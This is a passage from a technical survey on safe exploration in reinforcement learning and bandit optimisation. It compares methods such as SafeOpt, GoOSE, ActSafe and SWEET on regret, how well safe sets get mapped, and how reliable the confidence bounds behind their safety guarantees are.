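The best policy often lies just outside the set that the data can verify as safe. If it uses all of a cost budget of 10, any uncertainty about its cost puts the upper bound above 10, and the policy fails the test. Many proofs exclude this case. Wendl and colleagues assume that the best policy costs strictly less than the budget, and Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, note that work on safe optimisation with Gaussian processes typically makes a similar assumption. But an agent that stops just short of the limit usually loses little reward, so the objection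 matters most when a much better policy lies well outside the set.

### Does expansion need measurements at the edge?

Under the Lipschitz rule, a measurement at s′ verifies only the states within (l(s′) − h)/L of it, so the useful measurements are mostly near the edge of the verified set. With other models, a measurement can verify more distant states. For example, the warehouse robot verified the fast option by driving at medium speed, because grip matters at both speeds.

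Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) reuse their information rule in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*. The rule picks the measurement that reveals most about another option's safety, and it does not restrict the agent to the edge. If measurements at the edge are very noisy, the best place to measure may be further inside. The premise about the edge is therefore too strong, because the agent needs measurements that are informative about unverified options, wherever it takes them.

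### Does reward lead to those measurements?

An agent that is optimistic about reward, like Safe-UCB, never chooses an expander once the upper bound on its reward is below the true reward of another verified option. Early in learning, the bounds are wide and few expanders are ruled out this way, which is why the optimistic agent in the corridor reached the best cell by accident. An agent that already knows more about reward rules out more expanders, so its search for reward teaches it less about safety.

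Whether seeking reward expands the set of options verified as safe also depends on how reward and safety are related. In the problem that SafeOpt solves, one function measures both, so an option at the edge of the set is barely above the safety threshold and among the worst the agent may choose. An agent seeking only reward tends to avoid the edge, which makes it hard to reach a better option on the far side of a dip. If reward and risk rise together, as they often do with speed, the best verified option tends to be at the edge, and seeking reward expands the set.

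Exploring to learn safety made little difference in one experiment by Sui and colleagues. They used ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, and counted a recommendation as safe if the user's rating was at least the average of all ratings. SafeOpt reached slightly more films than Safe-UCB, but both soon found a film with the highest available rating. Ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so many films tie for best and the test is easy. The model was also linear in 20 features of each film, so a rating of one film gave information about many others.

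### Each half on its own

Bottero and colleagues combine two rules for choosing a measurement and examine what each would do alone. The reward rule picks the measurement that is expected to reveal the most about the highest achievable reward, and the safety rule is the information rule.

In a one-dimensional example, the verified set is an interval. The reward looks highest near the interval's left edge, but the best safe option lies beyond the right edge. The reward rule keeps measuring on the left because the right edge has a negligible chance of containing the optimum. The set therefore never grows far enough to the right for the agent to find the best option.

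In a second example, one function serves as both reward and safety. At first both rules choose the edge, since the best option might be there. After more readings that looks unlikely, so the reward rule moves to the interior, "effectively stopping the expansion of the safe set". The safety rule instead stays near the edge too long. Even after the set can grow no further, it keeps reducing the uncertainty there to very low levels before it turns to the interior, where the best option may be.

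The combined algorithm takes whichever measurement offers the most information about either safety or reward. The agent can compare the two directly because both are amounts of information. Bottero and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm eventually verifies the safety of the whole region that a learner with accuracy ε could reach, and learns the best value in that region to any desired precision.

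The examples show that the reward rule can fail, but not how often it does. The failure may also be temporary. The information available in the interior shrinks as readings accumulate, so the agent might eventually return to the edge, whereas Safe-UCB has no such mechanism for returning.

### Linear problems

A linear bandit is a simpler problem in which the agent repeatedly picks an action, a vector x, and receives a reward of θᵀx plus noise. In the safe version, each action also has a cost aᵀx that must not exceed a limit. The agent knows neither θ nor a. Halving an action halves its reward and its cost, so the agent can learn about an action by trying a smaller, safer version of it.

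Ordinary optimism can fail to reach the best safe action even when the problem is linear. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, simulated a two-dimensional problem in which the agent minimises a loss, observes only that loss, and must infer safety from it. The loss depends almost entirely on the action's first coordinate, while safety depends on both. One agent first took 1,054 random actions from a small region known to be safe, after which the set of actions it had verified as safe included the best one. Another agent was optimistic from the start and still had not verified that action after 50,000 rounds.

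With the simulation's parameters, the best action has a constraint value of about −2.3, well below the limit of 0.9. The optimistic agent probably failed because the loss gave it too little incentive to vary its actions in the ways that would have revealed this. Although this is a single, deliberately chosen problem, it shows that an optimistic agent can get stuck.

Amani and colleagues also calculate how long the random phase should last. If Δ is the gap between the best action's constraint value and the limit, the required number of rounds grows as 1/Δ². If Δ is positive and the agent knows its value, cumulative regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. If Δ is unknown or zero, the guarantee weakens to T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the two bounds are 1,000 and 10,000.

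### A larger reward bonus

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, dispense with the random phase. Their agent observes costs as well as rewards, and it knows one safe action whose cost c₀ is below the limit τ. The limit applies to the policy's average cost, and a policy may choose among actions at random. The agent runs the verified policy with the highest

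estimated reward + κ × uncertainty.

Ordinary optimism uses κ = 1. With rewards and costs between 0 and 1, Pacchiano and colleagues use κ = 1 + 2/(τ − c₀).

In an invented example, a drone picks one of three routes for each delivery, and its average cost must not exceed 0.5.

| Route | Estimated reward | Estimated cost | Uncertainty in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Standard | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
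| New | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The new route's cost could be as high as 0.9, so the drone may use it at most half the time, with the slow route for the other half. Under ordinary optimism, this mixture scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.7. The standard route scores 0.75, so the drone flies it every time and learns nothing about the new one.

With the larger bonus, κ = 1 + 2/0.4 = 6. The mixture then scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.8 + 2.4) = 1.7, so the drone flies it. Once its uncertainty about the new route falls to 0.1, the drone can use that route 80% of the time, and that share approaches 100% as the uncertainty approaches zero. If the estimates are right, the drone ends up with a reward of 0.8 instead of 0.75.

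The proof generalises this mixture. Suppose the best policy has reward r* and uncertainty w. Its cost is at most τ, but the agent's estimate may be w too high, and pessimism adds another w. The agent can therefore run the best policy with a probability of at least

η = (τ − c₀)/(τ − c₀ + 2w)

and take the safe action otherwise. Even if the reward estimate is w too low, this mixture scores at least η[r* + (κ − 1)w]. That is at least r* whenever (κ − 1)(τ − c₀) ≥ 2r*, and because r* is at most 1, the chosen κ is large enough.

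The policy the agent runs must score at least as high as the mixture. It can therefore earn less than r* only if its bonus makes up the difference, which means the agent is still uncertain about that policy. Running the policy reduces this uncertainty, so the shortfall cannot last.

The larger bonus makes the agent explore more, and the regret bound grows as d√T/(τ − c₀), where d is the number of dimensions. Halving the margin τ − c₀ doubles the bound. Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that with K separate options, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(KT) or 1/(τ − c₀)², whichever is larger, so a narrow margin makes the problem harder for any method. If the agent doesn't know c₀, it can first repeat the safe action to estimate the margin. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) also allows this step. The result does not apply directly to the problem that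 Amani and colleagues study, where the agent never observes the cost.

The idea extends to reinforcement learning. DOPE's reward bonus also has the margin between the budget and the baseline in its denominator. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) builds on a variant of Pacchiano and colleagues' method and likewise assumes a strictly safe policy.

Whether this counts as reaching the best policy by reward-seeking alone depends on how you view the bonus. The agent maximises a single score and has no separate stage for learning about safety. But with κ = 6, only a sixth of the bonus reflects how much better the reward might be. The rest compensates for the limit on how often the agent may try the new route, and in effect rewards the agent for expanding its set. An agent that counted only the reward it could plausibly earn would use κ = 1 and stay on the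 standard route.

### Choosing a direction and scaling back

Hutchinson and colleagues get a similar result without a fixed multiplier. Their algorithm, ROFUL, first finds the action with the highest plausible reward among those that might be safe, then scales it down until it is verified as safe.

Suppose a doctor can give each patient one of two drugs, and that benefit and toxicity are both proportional to the dose. Drug A has a benefit of 1 per unit and a known limit of 10 units. Drug B has a benefit of 2 per unit, and its limit is somewhere between 4 and 12 units. A doctor who compared only verified doses would always choose A, for a benefit of 10 instead of 8. ROFUL compares A's 10 with the 24 that B might achieve, so it gives B at its verified dose of 4 units. If the readings show that B's limit is at least 7 units, the dose rises to 7 and the benefit to 14. If they show that the limit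 is below 5 units, B can no longer beat A, and ROFUL switches to A.

As in GoOSE, a promising unverified option determines what the agent measures, but here the agent can measure a smaller dose of that option. A smaller dose is less informative. Halving it halves the effect but leaves the noise unchanged, so the agent needs four times as many readings for the same relative precision.

In simulations with ten random directions and 30 trials per setting, ROFUL had lower regret on average than the larger-bonus method when the cost limit was between 0.25 and 1. With limits between 0.05 and 0.25, the two did about equally well, and the larger-bonus method gave more consistent results. An agent can also enlarge the safe set deliberately with similar regret. The algorithm in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) does this by combining known safe actions with exploratory ones,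 and its expected regret grows no faster than √T·log T.

All of this depends on being able to take an uncertain action only partly or only some of the time. A robot in the corridor cannot half-enter a cell, and entering it one time in ten would still break a limit that applies at every state. A limit on expected total cost leaves more room, because an agent can choose at random which policy to run in each episode. With a budget of 10, a backup policy that costs 2 and an untried policy that costs at most 100, the agent could run the untried policy in about 8% of episodes and stay within budget on average. In principle, a large enough bonus can therefore also drive expansion in a CMDP of this kind, but the designer would have to accept that some episodes with the untried policy might go very badly.

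### ActSafe against greedy, uniform and optimistic agents

As and colleagues tested the objection with neural networks. They adapted three simulated robot tasks from the Safety-Gym benchmark to make the reward sparse, with no intermediate rewards to guide the robot. They compared ActSafe with a greedy version that skipped the first phase and collected data only for the task reward. Both agents had a warm-up of 200,000 steps without safety requirements, less than 5% of the data. ActSafe did substantially better on all three tasks and exceeded the cost limit only once, in the go-to-goal task.

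This supports learning about the environment before seeking reward, but it does not show that the safe set is the reason. A greedy agent with sparse rewards can fail even when nothing is unsafe, because it rarely finds the reward.

A second test compared four ways of exploring. A cart had to swing a pole upright, again with a sparse reward and with a penalty for large actions.

| Agent | How it explored | Found a non-trivial policy |
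|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Sought model uncertainty, then the task reward | Yes, the best of the four |
| Optimistic | Sought the task reward plus a bonus for model uncertainty | Yes |
| Greedy | Sought only the task reward | No |
| Uniform | Took random actions while exploring | No |

The uniform agent explored unsafely at first, but freedom from the safety limit was not enough for it to succeed. According to As and colleagues, it failed because its exploration was undirected.

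The optimistic agent had the task reward in its objective throughout and still learned a useful policy, although ActSafe's was better. This weakens the case for a separate stage without reward. However, the optimistic agent's bonus was for uncertainty about the dynamics, so, like SOOPER's bonus, it can also lead to less pessimistic cost estimates. The result therefore doesn't justify optimism about reward in Safe-UCB's sense.

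These comparisons therefore favour giving the agent a bonus for uncertainty over having it seek reward alone, but they are weaker evidence on whether the bonus must come first. A more direct test of the objection would give every agent frequent rewards and put the best policy beyond a stretch of safe but low-reward behaviour. The greedy agent could then fail only because it had not expanded its safe set.

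## What learning safety costs, and when it pays

A larger safe set can lead to a better policy, but learning it takes steps the agent could have used to earn reward. How big this loss looks depends largely on how researchers measure it.

### Simple and cumulative regret

As in the corridor, simple regret ignores whatever the agent loses while mapping, and cumulative regret counts it.

In an invented example, a robot will run for 8,000 episodes. Mapping safety to an accuracy of ε takes 1/ε² episodes, and the robot loses 1 unit of reward in each. It then follows a policy that gets ε less reward per episode than the best one.

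| Accuracy ε | Episodes of mapping | Lost while mapping | Lost afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 790 | 890 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 400 | 380 | 780 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 110 | 2,610 |

An accuracy of 0.02 gives the lowest simple regret of the three but by far the highest cumulative regret, because the robot spends nearly a third of its episodes mapping. Even with the best ε for each run length N, cumulative regret grows as N^(2/3), faster than the √N of a method such as DOPE, which keeps improving its policy.

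An engineer tuning a controller on a test rig may care only about the final policy, but a doctor should care about the total performance of all the settings tried, because patients live with each one.

Wendl and colleagues object to mapping first because of what the agent can lose along the way. They add that the agent wastes computation and experience on an auxiliary policy unrelated to its task. Their main experiments compared their own method, SOOPER, with SAILR, which also relies on a backup policy, and with two standard constrained learners. None of these three baselines starts by mapping, so the experiments don't test whether SOOPER has an advantage over mapping first.

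### A mapping phase with a regret bound

A method can map first and still have a bound on cumulative regret, at least in the simpler problem where the agent can try any verified option next. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved one for an algorithm called SGP-UCB. For the first T′ rounds, the agent picks options at random from the seed set. After that it always picks the verified option with the highest upper bound on reward, as Safe-UCB does. With high probability, its regret over T rounds is at most

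B·T′ + √(C·T·β_T·γ_T).

B bounds the difference in reward between any two options, C depends on the noise, √β_T is the confidence multiplier, and γ_T is the most information that T readings could yield about the reward. The first term accounts for the reward lost to mapping, and the second for the usual loss from learning the reward.

The mapping phase has to be long enough for the agent to verify the best option. That option's safety is at least ε above the threshold, so the agent can verify it once the confidence interval there is no wider than ε. When a finite number of features determines safety, this takes about

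T′ = 8σ²β_T/(λε²)

rounds, where σ² is the noise variance and λ measures how well the seed options cover all the features. Halving ε quadruples T′. But T′ grows only logarithmically with T, so mapping takes up a vanishing share of a long run.

The benchmark here is the best option whose safety exceeds the threshold by at least ε. If a better option lies closer to the threshold, the agent may miss its extra reward in every round, and this measure of regret won't include the loss. However, the benchmark does include options that unsafe ones cut off from the seed, while the guarantees for SafeOpt and StageOpt leave those options out.

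The agent can verify such distant options only if the seed set is varied enough to predict safety everywhere. If safety is linear in d features, d independent options are enough. For a squared-exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth functions, the number of options the analysis requires grows roughly as (d + log(T/ε))^d.

In simulations with 100 options and 500 rounds, the ranking of the algorithms depended on the size of the seed set. With 21 to 25 seed options, SGP-UCB had lower average regret than StageOpt and a version of SafeOpt. With 11 to 20, StageOpt did better, and with ten or fewer, SGP-UCB did poorly. A version of SGP-UCB without the mapping phase did poorly in all three cases. It never expanded its safe set properly, and its regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. A phase of learning about safety can therefore reduce total regret, even when the rounds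 spent on it count toward that total.

The simulations don't test the theorem's value of T′, however. Amani and colleagues ended the mapping phase once the safe set had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at most. With their settings, the formula for this kind of kernel would require more than 70,000 rounds of mapping, but each run lasted only 500 rounds.

### GoOSE against full mapping

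GoOSE investigates only the options its adviser proposes, so it should need fewer measurements than mapping the whole safe set. Turchetta and colleagues first tested this on 40 random functions of one variable and ten of two variables. With GP-UCB as the adviser, GoOSE's average regret fell faster than that of SafeOpt and StageOpt. The gap was wider in two dimensions, where the safe set has a longer boundary, more of which is irrelevant to finding the best option.

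The tests used the same function for reward and safety, so measurements at the edge of the safe set yielded especially low reward. If reward rose with risk, those measurements would yield more, and GoOSE's advantage would probably shrink.

In the other tests, the agent had to find a safe path to a given goal. Turchetta and colleagues generated 800 grid worlds, with sides of 20 to 90 cells, and found that GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP, the full mapper. They then simulated 64 Mars scenarios, using four start and goal pairs on each of 16 maps. The maps had sides of 100 to 150 cells, each 10 metres wide. The third method, which Wachi and colleagues published in 2018, weights uncertain states by the reward they could lead to. All figures are relative to SafeMDP.

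| Method | Measurements before finding a path | Exploration cost | Computing time per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| Wachi and colleagues, 2018 | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest measurements, but its exploration cost was about 18 times that of the 2018 method. Turchetta and colleagues expected this, because the 2018 method is designed to minimise the cost of the route, while GoOSE chooses targets to save measurements. They suggest that GoOSE could give lower priority to targets far from the agent.

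Which method is more efficient therefore depends on which resource is limited. If each measurement is a slow laboratory test, GoOSE has the advantage. If the rover takes readings as it drives and its battery is the limit, the 2018 method uses much less power. However, it may miss an existing safe path, whereas GoOSE is guaranteed to find any path that a learner with accuracy ε could verify as safe.

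The comparison also understates how many measurements a complete map takes, because it includes SafeMDP's measurements only until the first path appears, when much of the terrain may still be unmapped.

### SBSRL against ActSafe

SBSRL explores deliberately only when the policy with the highest predicted reward would be too uninformative. Vignola and colleagues compared it with two versions of ActSafe on swinging up a simulated pendulum. One version explored without the task reward for three episodes, the other for five. Over five random seeds, SBSRL reached a near-optimal policy sooner than either version.

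This is direct evidence that a separate exploration stage can waste time, but it comes from one small task. The designer has to choose the length of ActSafe's first stage, and a shorter stage might have done better. SBSRL's theorem bounds only simple regret, so it doesn't guarantee that SBSRL will progress faster.

The result is compatible with ActSafe's success on tasks with sparse rewards. An agent gives up little return in an episode of pure exploration if it would rarely have found any reward anyway, but it gives up more if it can already earn a good return.

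### A larger map on Martian terrain

Murali and colleagues report a test in which the method that built the larger map also earned a much higher reward. They compared CoLSAFE-MDP, which keeps mapping until its safety estimate for every verified state reaches a chosen accuracy, with the version of SNO-MDP that can stop mapping early. The test used random rewards on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees were unsafe.

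| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Verified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward while exploring | 0.561 | 0.556 |
| Mean reward afterwards | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1, while exploring |
| Computing time while exploring | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |

The figure of 1,979 cannot be right for the grid the paper describes. A 40 by 40 grid has 1,600 cells, and Murali and colleagues state that one-sixth of them are unsafe, which leaves about 1,333 safe ones. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. If the baseline's 674 is correct, verifying every safe cell would give only about twice the baseline's total, but the paper reports nearly three times as many.

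The baseline also stops expanding early by design, so the number of verified states is a poor measure of its success.

The rewards are more relevant. CoLSAFE-MDP earned only 0.006 less per step than the baseline's final policy while mapping, and 0.414 more afterwards. If these figures are right, each step after mapping made up for roughly 70 steps of mapping. Mapping lost so little reward because the rewards were random and unrelated to safety, so the agent could expect about average reward wherever it went.

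It is less clear that early stopping caused the baseline's low reward, because the two methods also use different statistical models, and Murali and colleagues had to change SNO-MDP's published settings to reproduce its earlier results. On a synthetic 20 by 20 grid, both methods found about equally good rewards, so the larger map brought no benefit there.

CoLSAFE-MDP also saves computing time but not measurements. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that it expands its safe set more cautiously than the baseline and needs more iterations. It therefore suits a rover with a weak processor but not a doctor who can run only a few trials.

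### When the agent can reuse the map

Learning a full map is more likely to be worthwhile if the agent will face many tasks in the same environment. By a rough estimate from the Mars figures, GoOSE's total exploration would match SafeMDP's after about eight goals, if every new goal takes 12.7% of the exploration SafeMDP needed. The 2018 method would take more than 140 goals to reach that total.

The real break-even points are probably later, because SafeMDP might have had to keep exploring to complete its map, and the other two methods can also retain what they learned about safety. GoOSE's worst-case bound on safety measurements covers all proposals together, even if they come from different tasks. So an agent that investigates one goal at a time gradually builds its own map and skips the parts that no task requires.

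Repeated tasks alone therefore don't justify mapping first. It also matters when exploration is least disruptive. A company might supervise a robot for a week before putting it to work, and after that every delay would hold up customers. One systematic sweep can also involve less travel than many separate trips. And if nobody has chosen the tasks yet, a goal-directed explorer has no goal to follow.

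A map of safe areas also helps when rewards change while the agent is working. Suppose a warehouse moves its most urgent orders to a different aisle every hour. A robot that already knows which aisles are safe can replan at once, while a goal-directed robot may still be checking whether an aisle is safe when the orders move again.

A change in the safety limit is harder to handle. A rover that has mapped slopes up to 30 degrees can follow a new limit of 25 degrees immediately, as long as it can still get home. If the limit rises to 35 degrees, it has to explore again, because it has never been allowed onto the steeper ground.

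### Exploring before there is a reward

Reward-free reinforcement learning is the extreme case of reuse, because the agent explores without any reward and must then be able to solve whatever task it receives. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, asked how much longer this takes when the agent must also stay safe. They mention self-driving cars, where a reward is hard to specify, and mobile phone networks, which have to balance many performance measures.

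The problem has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. An episode's total reward and cost each lie between 0 and 1. While exploring, the agent knows the cost of each action but not where the action leads. The expected cost of every policy it runs must stay within a limit τ. Later it receives a reward function, and possibly a new cost function and limit. It must then produce a safe policy within ε of the best one without exploring further.

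The guarantee rests on two main assumptions:

- The agent knows a baseline policy whose expected cost is at most τ − κ, and it knows the margin κ.
- For every safety limit the agent will face, some policy stays below the limit by at least Δ_min.

The algorithm, SWEET, runs the baseline until its model predicts the baseline's cost well enough. It then runs the most uncertain policy among those whose predicted cost plus uncertainty is within the limit. Exploration ends when none of those policies has an uncertainty above a chosen threshold.

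This resembles ActSafe's first phase, but the guarantee here compares the final policy with the best of all safe policies, not just those the agent could reach in a given number of expansions. The proof works by mixing policies. Suppose a policy is too dangerous to run in every episode, but the agent could run it with a probability of 5%, and the baseline otherwise, without exceeding the limit on expected cost. The measure of uncertainty is concave, so this mixture has at least 5% of the dangerous policy's uncertainty. If the mixture's uncertainty is at most 0.001 when exploration ends, the dangerous policy's own uncertainty is at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. The agent can therefore predict the results of policies that were too dangerous to run in every episode during exploration. This argument, like others that use mixtures, requires the limit to be on expected cost.

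Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, exploration is safe and takes at most on the order of

HSA·(S + log(1/δ))·[1/(Δ²u²) + 1/κ²]

episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here Δ is the gap between the exploration limit and the lowest achievable cost, and u is the smallest of ε/2, Δ_min/2, εΔ_min/5, τ/4 and κ/16.

Without any safety limit, the bound becomes HS²A/ε², which matches the best earlier result for exploring without a reward. The safe version depends on S, A, H and ε in the same way, so safety adds "nearly no" samples if the safety margins are treated as constants, as they are in the title. But small margins can make the bound much larger. If Δ = 0.1, the factor 1/Δ² makes the main term 100 times larger. If the later task has its own safety limit and Δ_min is also 0.1, the main term is 10,000 times larger, again ignoring constants. These are upper bounds,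 so the number of samples actually needed may be lower.

The baseline's margin κ matters less, because for small ε it affects only the part of the bound that does not grow as ε shrinks. κ matters more in a second version of SWEET, for problems with very many states whose transitions follow a simpler hidden structure. To learn this structure, the agent must take random actions at some steps, and to stay safe it may do so with a probability of only κ/6. A baseline close to the limit therefore slows all exploration, and 1/κ² also multiplies the bound's main term.

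Huang and colleagues compare safe and unrestricted exploration, both without a reward. In either case the agent has to prepare for every possible task, so the result does not show that an agent with one known task should ignore its reward.

ActSafe provides some practical evidence that an agent can use what it learned without a reward. In the pendulum test with Gaussian processes, As and colleagues used the model learned this way to plan a swing-up the agent had never practised, and the plan worked well. The pendulum had only this one task, so the test does not measure how much less learning a second or third task would need. With neural networks, As and colleagues note that the agent often needs further learning once it has the task reward, so even a reusable model may not let it start a new task without more learning.

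## How far the safety guarantees can be trusted

If an agent's safety bounds are correct, measuring at the edge of the verified safe set is as safe as staying well inside it. But measuring there is riskier when the bounds are wrong, because options near the edge have the least margin for error.

### Errors at the boundary

The safety of a region fixed in advance depends on the designers' model. The monitor for the vehicle approaching an obstacle was designed for brakes that could slow it at 2 m/s². If worn brakes manage only 1.5 m/s², then at 4 m/s, with 10 metres to spare, the monitor still allows an acceleration of 0.74 m/s², and the vehicle would travel almost 12 metres before stopping. Coasting would still be safe, at about 9.3 metres. The error therefore matters only near the limit, but the agent can spend much of its time there, because projection takes the vehicle to the limit whenever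 the learner proposes a higher acceleration.

Some methods let the agent leave a known safe region as long as it is expected to return. In *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026) describe a controller that may explore outside the region if every path it predicts ends back inside. Their proof assumes that the designers supply the region and a backup controller that can keep the system there forever. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose assumed mass was within 1% of the true mass, so the test shows little about how well the method works with a poor model.

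Expanding the safe set adds another source of error because it extrapolates from measurements. If the Lipschitz constant L is set too low by ΔL, the expansion rule can overstate safety by up to ΔL·d at a distance d from the measured state.

In the corridor, safety falls by 0.9 per cell between cells 8 and 10, so L = 1 was high enough. If the designers had chosen L = 0.5, the lower bound of 1.1 from the reading at cell 8 would have given cell 10 a lower bound of 1.1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.1. Cell 10 would then have joined the verified set, although its true safety is −0.5. A visit to cell 9 would not have revealed the mistake. With a measurement error of up to 0.2, the readings of 1.3 at cell 8 and 0.4 at cell 9 are consistent with true values of 1.1 and 0.6, a drop of exactly 0.5.

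This error affects the three agents differently. The reward-seeker stays at cell 4 and never verifies cell 10. The goal-directed explorer wrongly verifies cell 10 but stays at cell 8 for the reward. If the corridor continued past cell 10, the full mapper would enter cell 10 next, because that cell would be the most uncertain expander. Mapping therefore adds risk when L is too low, but a high reward can lead an agent to the same cell. If cell 10 had a reward of 2, the goal-directed explorer would go there too. Likewise, an agent with a cost budget often gets the most reward by using nearly all of its budget, which leaves little room for error.

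### Proved bounds and the bounds in use

Gaussian-process methods also need a constant that describes how irregular the safety function can be. Their lower bound is μ − βσ, and the proofs require a multiplier such as

β = B + (R/ν)·√(ln det(I + K/ν²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Here R describes the size of the noise, ν² is the noise variance in the model, K is the kernel matrix, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. B is an upper bound on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that the kernel defines.

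This norm measures how irregular a function is relative to the kernel. If two settings have a kernel value of 0.9, a function that equals 1 at both can have a norm as low as 1.03, but one that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second has a norm of at least 4.47. A sudden drop from safe to unsafe therefore requires a large B.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found no way to get a usable value of B from realistic knowledge about a system. Designers can't find a good β by trial and error either, because a bad choice could cause an accident.

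In practice, researchers usually set β to a convenient number. The SafeMDP experiments used 2, and Turchetta and colleagues used 3 for GoOSE instead of the value in their theorem. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a proved value. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) makes the same criticism of most later algorithms.

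To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one randomly generated function.

| How they set β | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Proved formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Proved formula with the norm understated as 2.5 | 1,338 |

With δ = 0.01, the guarantee would allow violations in about 100 runs. The Lipschitz constant was 10% above the function's steepest slope, so the violations came from the confidence bounds. The proved formula worked when its inputs were correct, but the guarantee was meaningless when the norm was wrong.

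The 29% violation rate may not be typical, since it comes from one function with a safety threshold only slightly below the function's average value. In a test with 100 functions, bounds with β = 2 failed to contain the whole function for 27% of the data sets on average. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, so a fixed β may work well for some functions and badly for others, and a designer who doesn't know the function can't tell which to expect.

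### Replacing or estimating the norm

A very high B is safe but can stop the agent from exploring. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) ran SafeOpt on a function with a norm of 5. SafeOpt made unsafe measurements with B = 1, and with B = 25 it was too cautious to find the best option in the time allowed.

LoSBO, an algorithm by Fiedler and colleagues, removes the norm from the safety test. After a reading y at one setting, it verifies any setting at distance d for which

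y − E − L·d ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The corridor robots followed the same rule. The Gaussian process now only helps choose what to measure, so a poor β can waste readings but can't make the agent unsafe. If L and E are correct, the agent is certain to stay safe.

The tradeoff is that LoSBO is not guaranteed to find the whole reachable safe set, and it still needs L. Engineers can interpret L as a maximum rate of change, which makes it easier to discuss than a norm, but Tokmak and colleagues consider it similarly hard to estimate. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also says that finding an upper bound on L is not trivial in practice.

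Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate B from data. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and ranks them by norm. At their settings, it can discard nearly 80 of the highest norms and use the next highest as B. In a test with 200 functions, the estimate was too low only twice.

The resulting guarantee is looser than it may sound, because at these settings the theorem gives 99% confidence only that a run stays safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. It also assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption imposes a prior belief about the function. Instead of guessing B, the designer has to choose a way of generating random functions that resemble the real system.

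Data from safe controllers can also be misleading about what lies beyond the safety boundary. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a constant *a* at every step. After 100,000 steps, a distance of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if *a* = 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 if *a* = 1.0001. A tiny change in a controller can therefore have a very large effect at the point where the system becomes unstable, so an estimate based on well-behaved controllers may miss the danger. This is the best reason to think that exploring at the boundary adds risk.

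The problem remained open in August 2026. Jagdt and colleagues make the confidence bounds much faster to compute for large data sets, but their method still needs B. In their simulation, they estimated B beforehand from noise-free samples of the model's error, which a real robot could not collect. The theorems of Vignola and colleagues and those of As and colleagues also assume a known B, which in these theorems limits how irregular the unknown dynamics can be.

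### Planning with the average model

An agent could skip these bounds and check safety with its average model alone. Vignola and colleagues tried this on a simulated pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. Over five random seeds, SBSRL stayed within the safety limit in every episode, while the version that used only the average model broke it in both tasks. The same thing happened on the real race car, where safety was measured by the energy lost in collisions, and when As and colleagues removed pessimism from ActSafe.

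An average model can fail this way even if it overestimates cost as often as it underestimates it. Suppose ten policies all have a true cost of 27, the budget is 25, and each estimate may be wrong by up to 4. Some estimates will probably fall below 25, and the agent will choose among those policies, whose costs the model underestimates. If the agent added 4 to every estimate, it would correctly reject all ten.

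These tests show that an agent needs some allowance for uncertainty. They are weaker evidence that the allowance was the right size, since a larger one than necessary would also have prevented the violations.

### Data from before the guarantee starts

ActSafe did not directly penalise unsafe behaviour during the 200,000 warm-up steps of its image-based tasks, which amount to 200 episodes of 1,000 steps each. As and colleagues argue that a neural network with random initial weights cannot judge safety without prior knowledge, and that designers could collect the first data in a supervised setting.

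ActSafe's theorem covers every episode, so experiments with a warm-up do not test its guarantee. A warm-up is reasonable when training a robot that can survive some accidents in a padded room, but for a rover or a patient it could be the most dangerous part of learning.

Vignola and colleagues prepared their race car using data recorded from the real car. The guarantee also does not cover any risk taken to collect such data.

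### Safe regions that do not touch

Suppose a robot arm is stable when its controller gain is between 1 and 2 or between 5 and 6, but shakes dangerously at 3 or 4. An agent that starts at 1.5 and expands its safe range step by step will never reach 5, even if that gain works best. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) crosses such gaps by starting an unverified policy and stopping it before it does harm.

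Their algorithm works in three stages:

1. Use SafeOpt to explore policies from the usual starting state.
2. Vary the starting state as well, to learn which policies are safe from which states.
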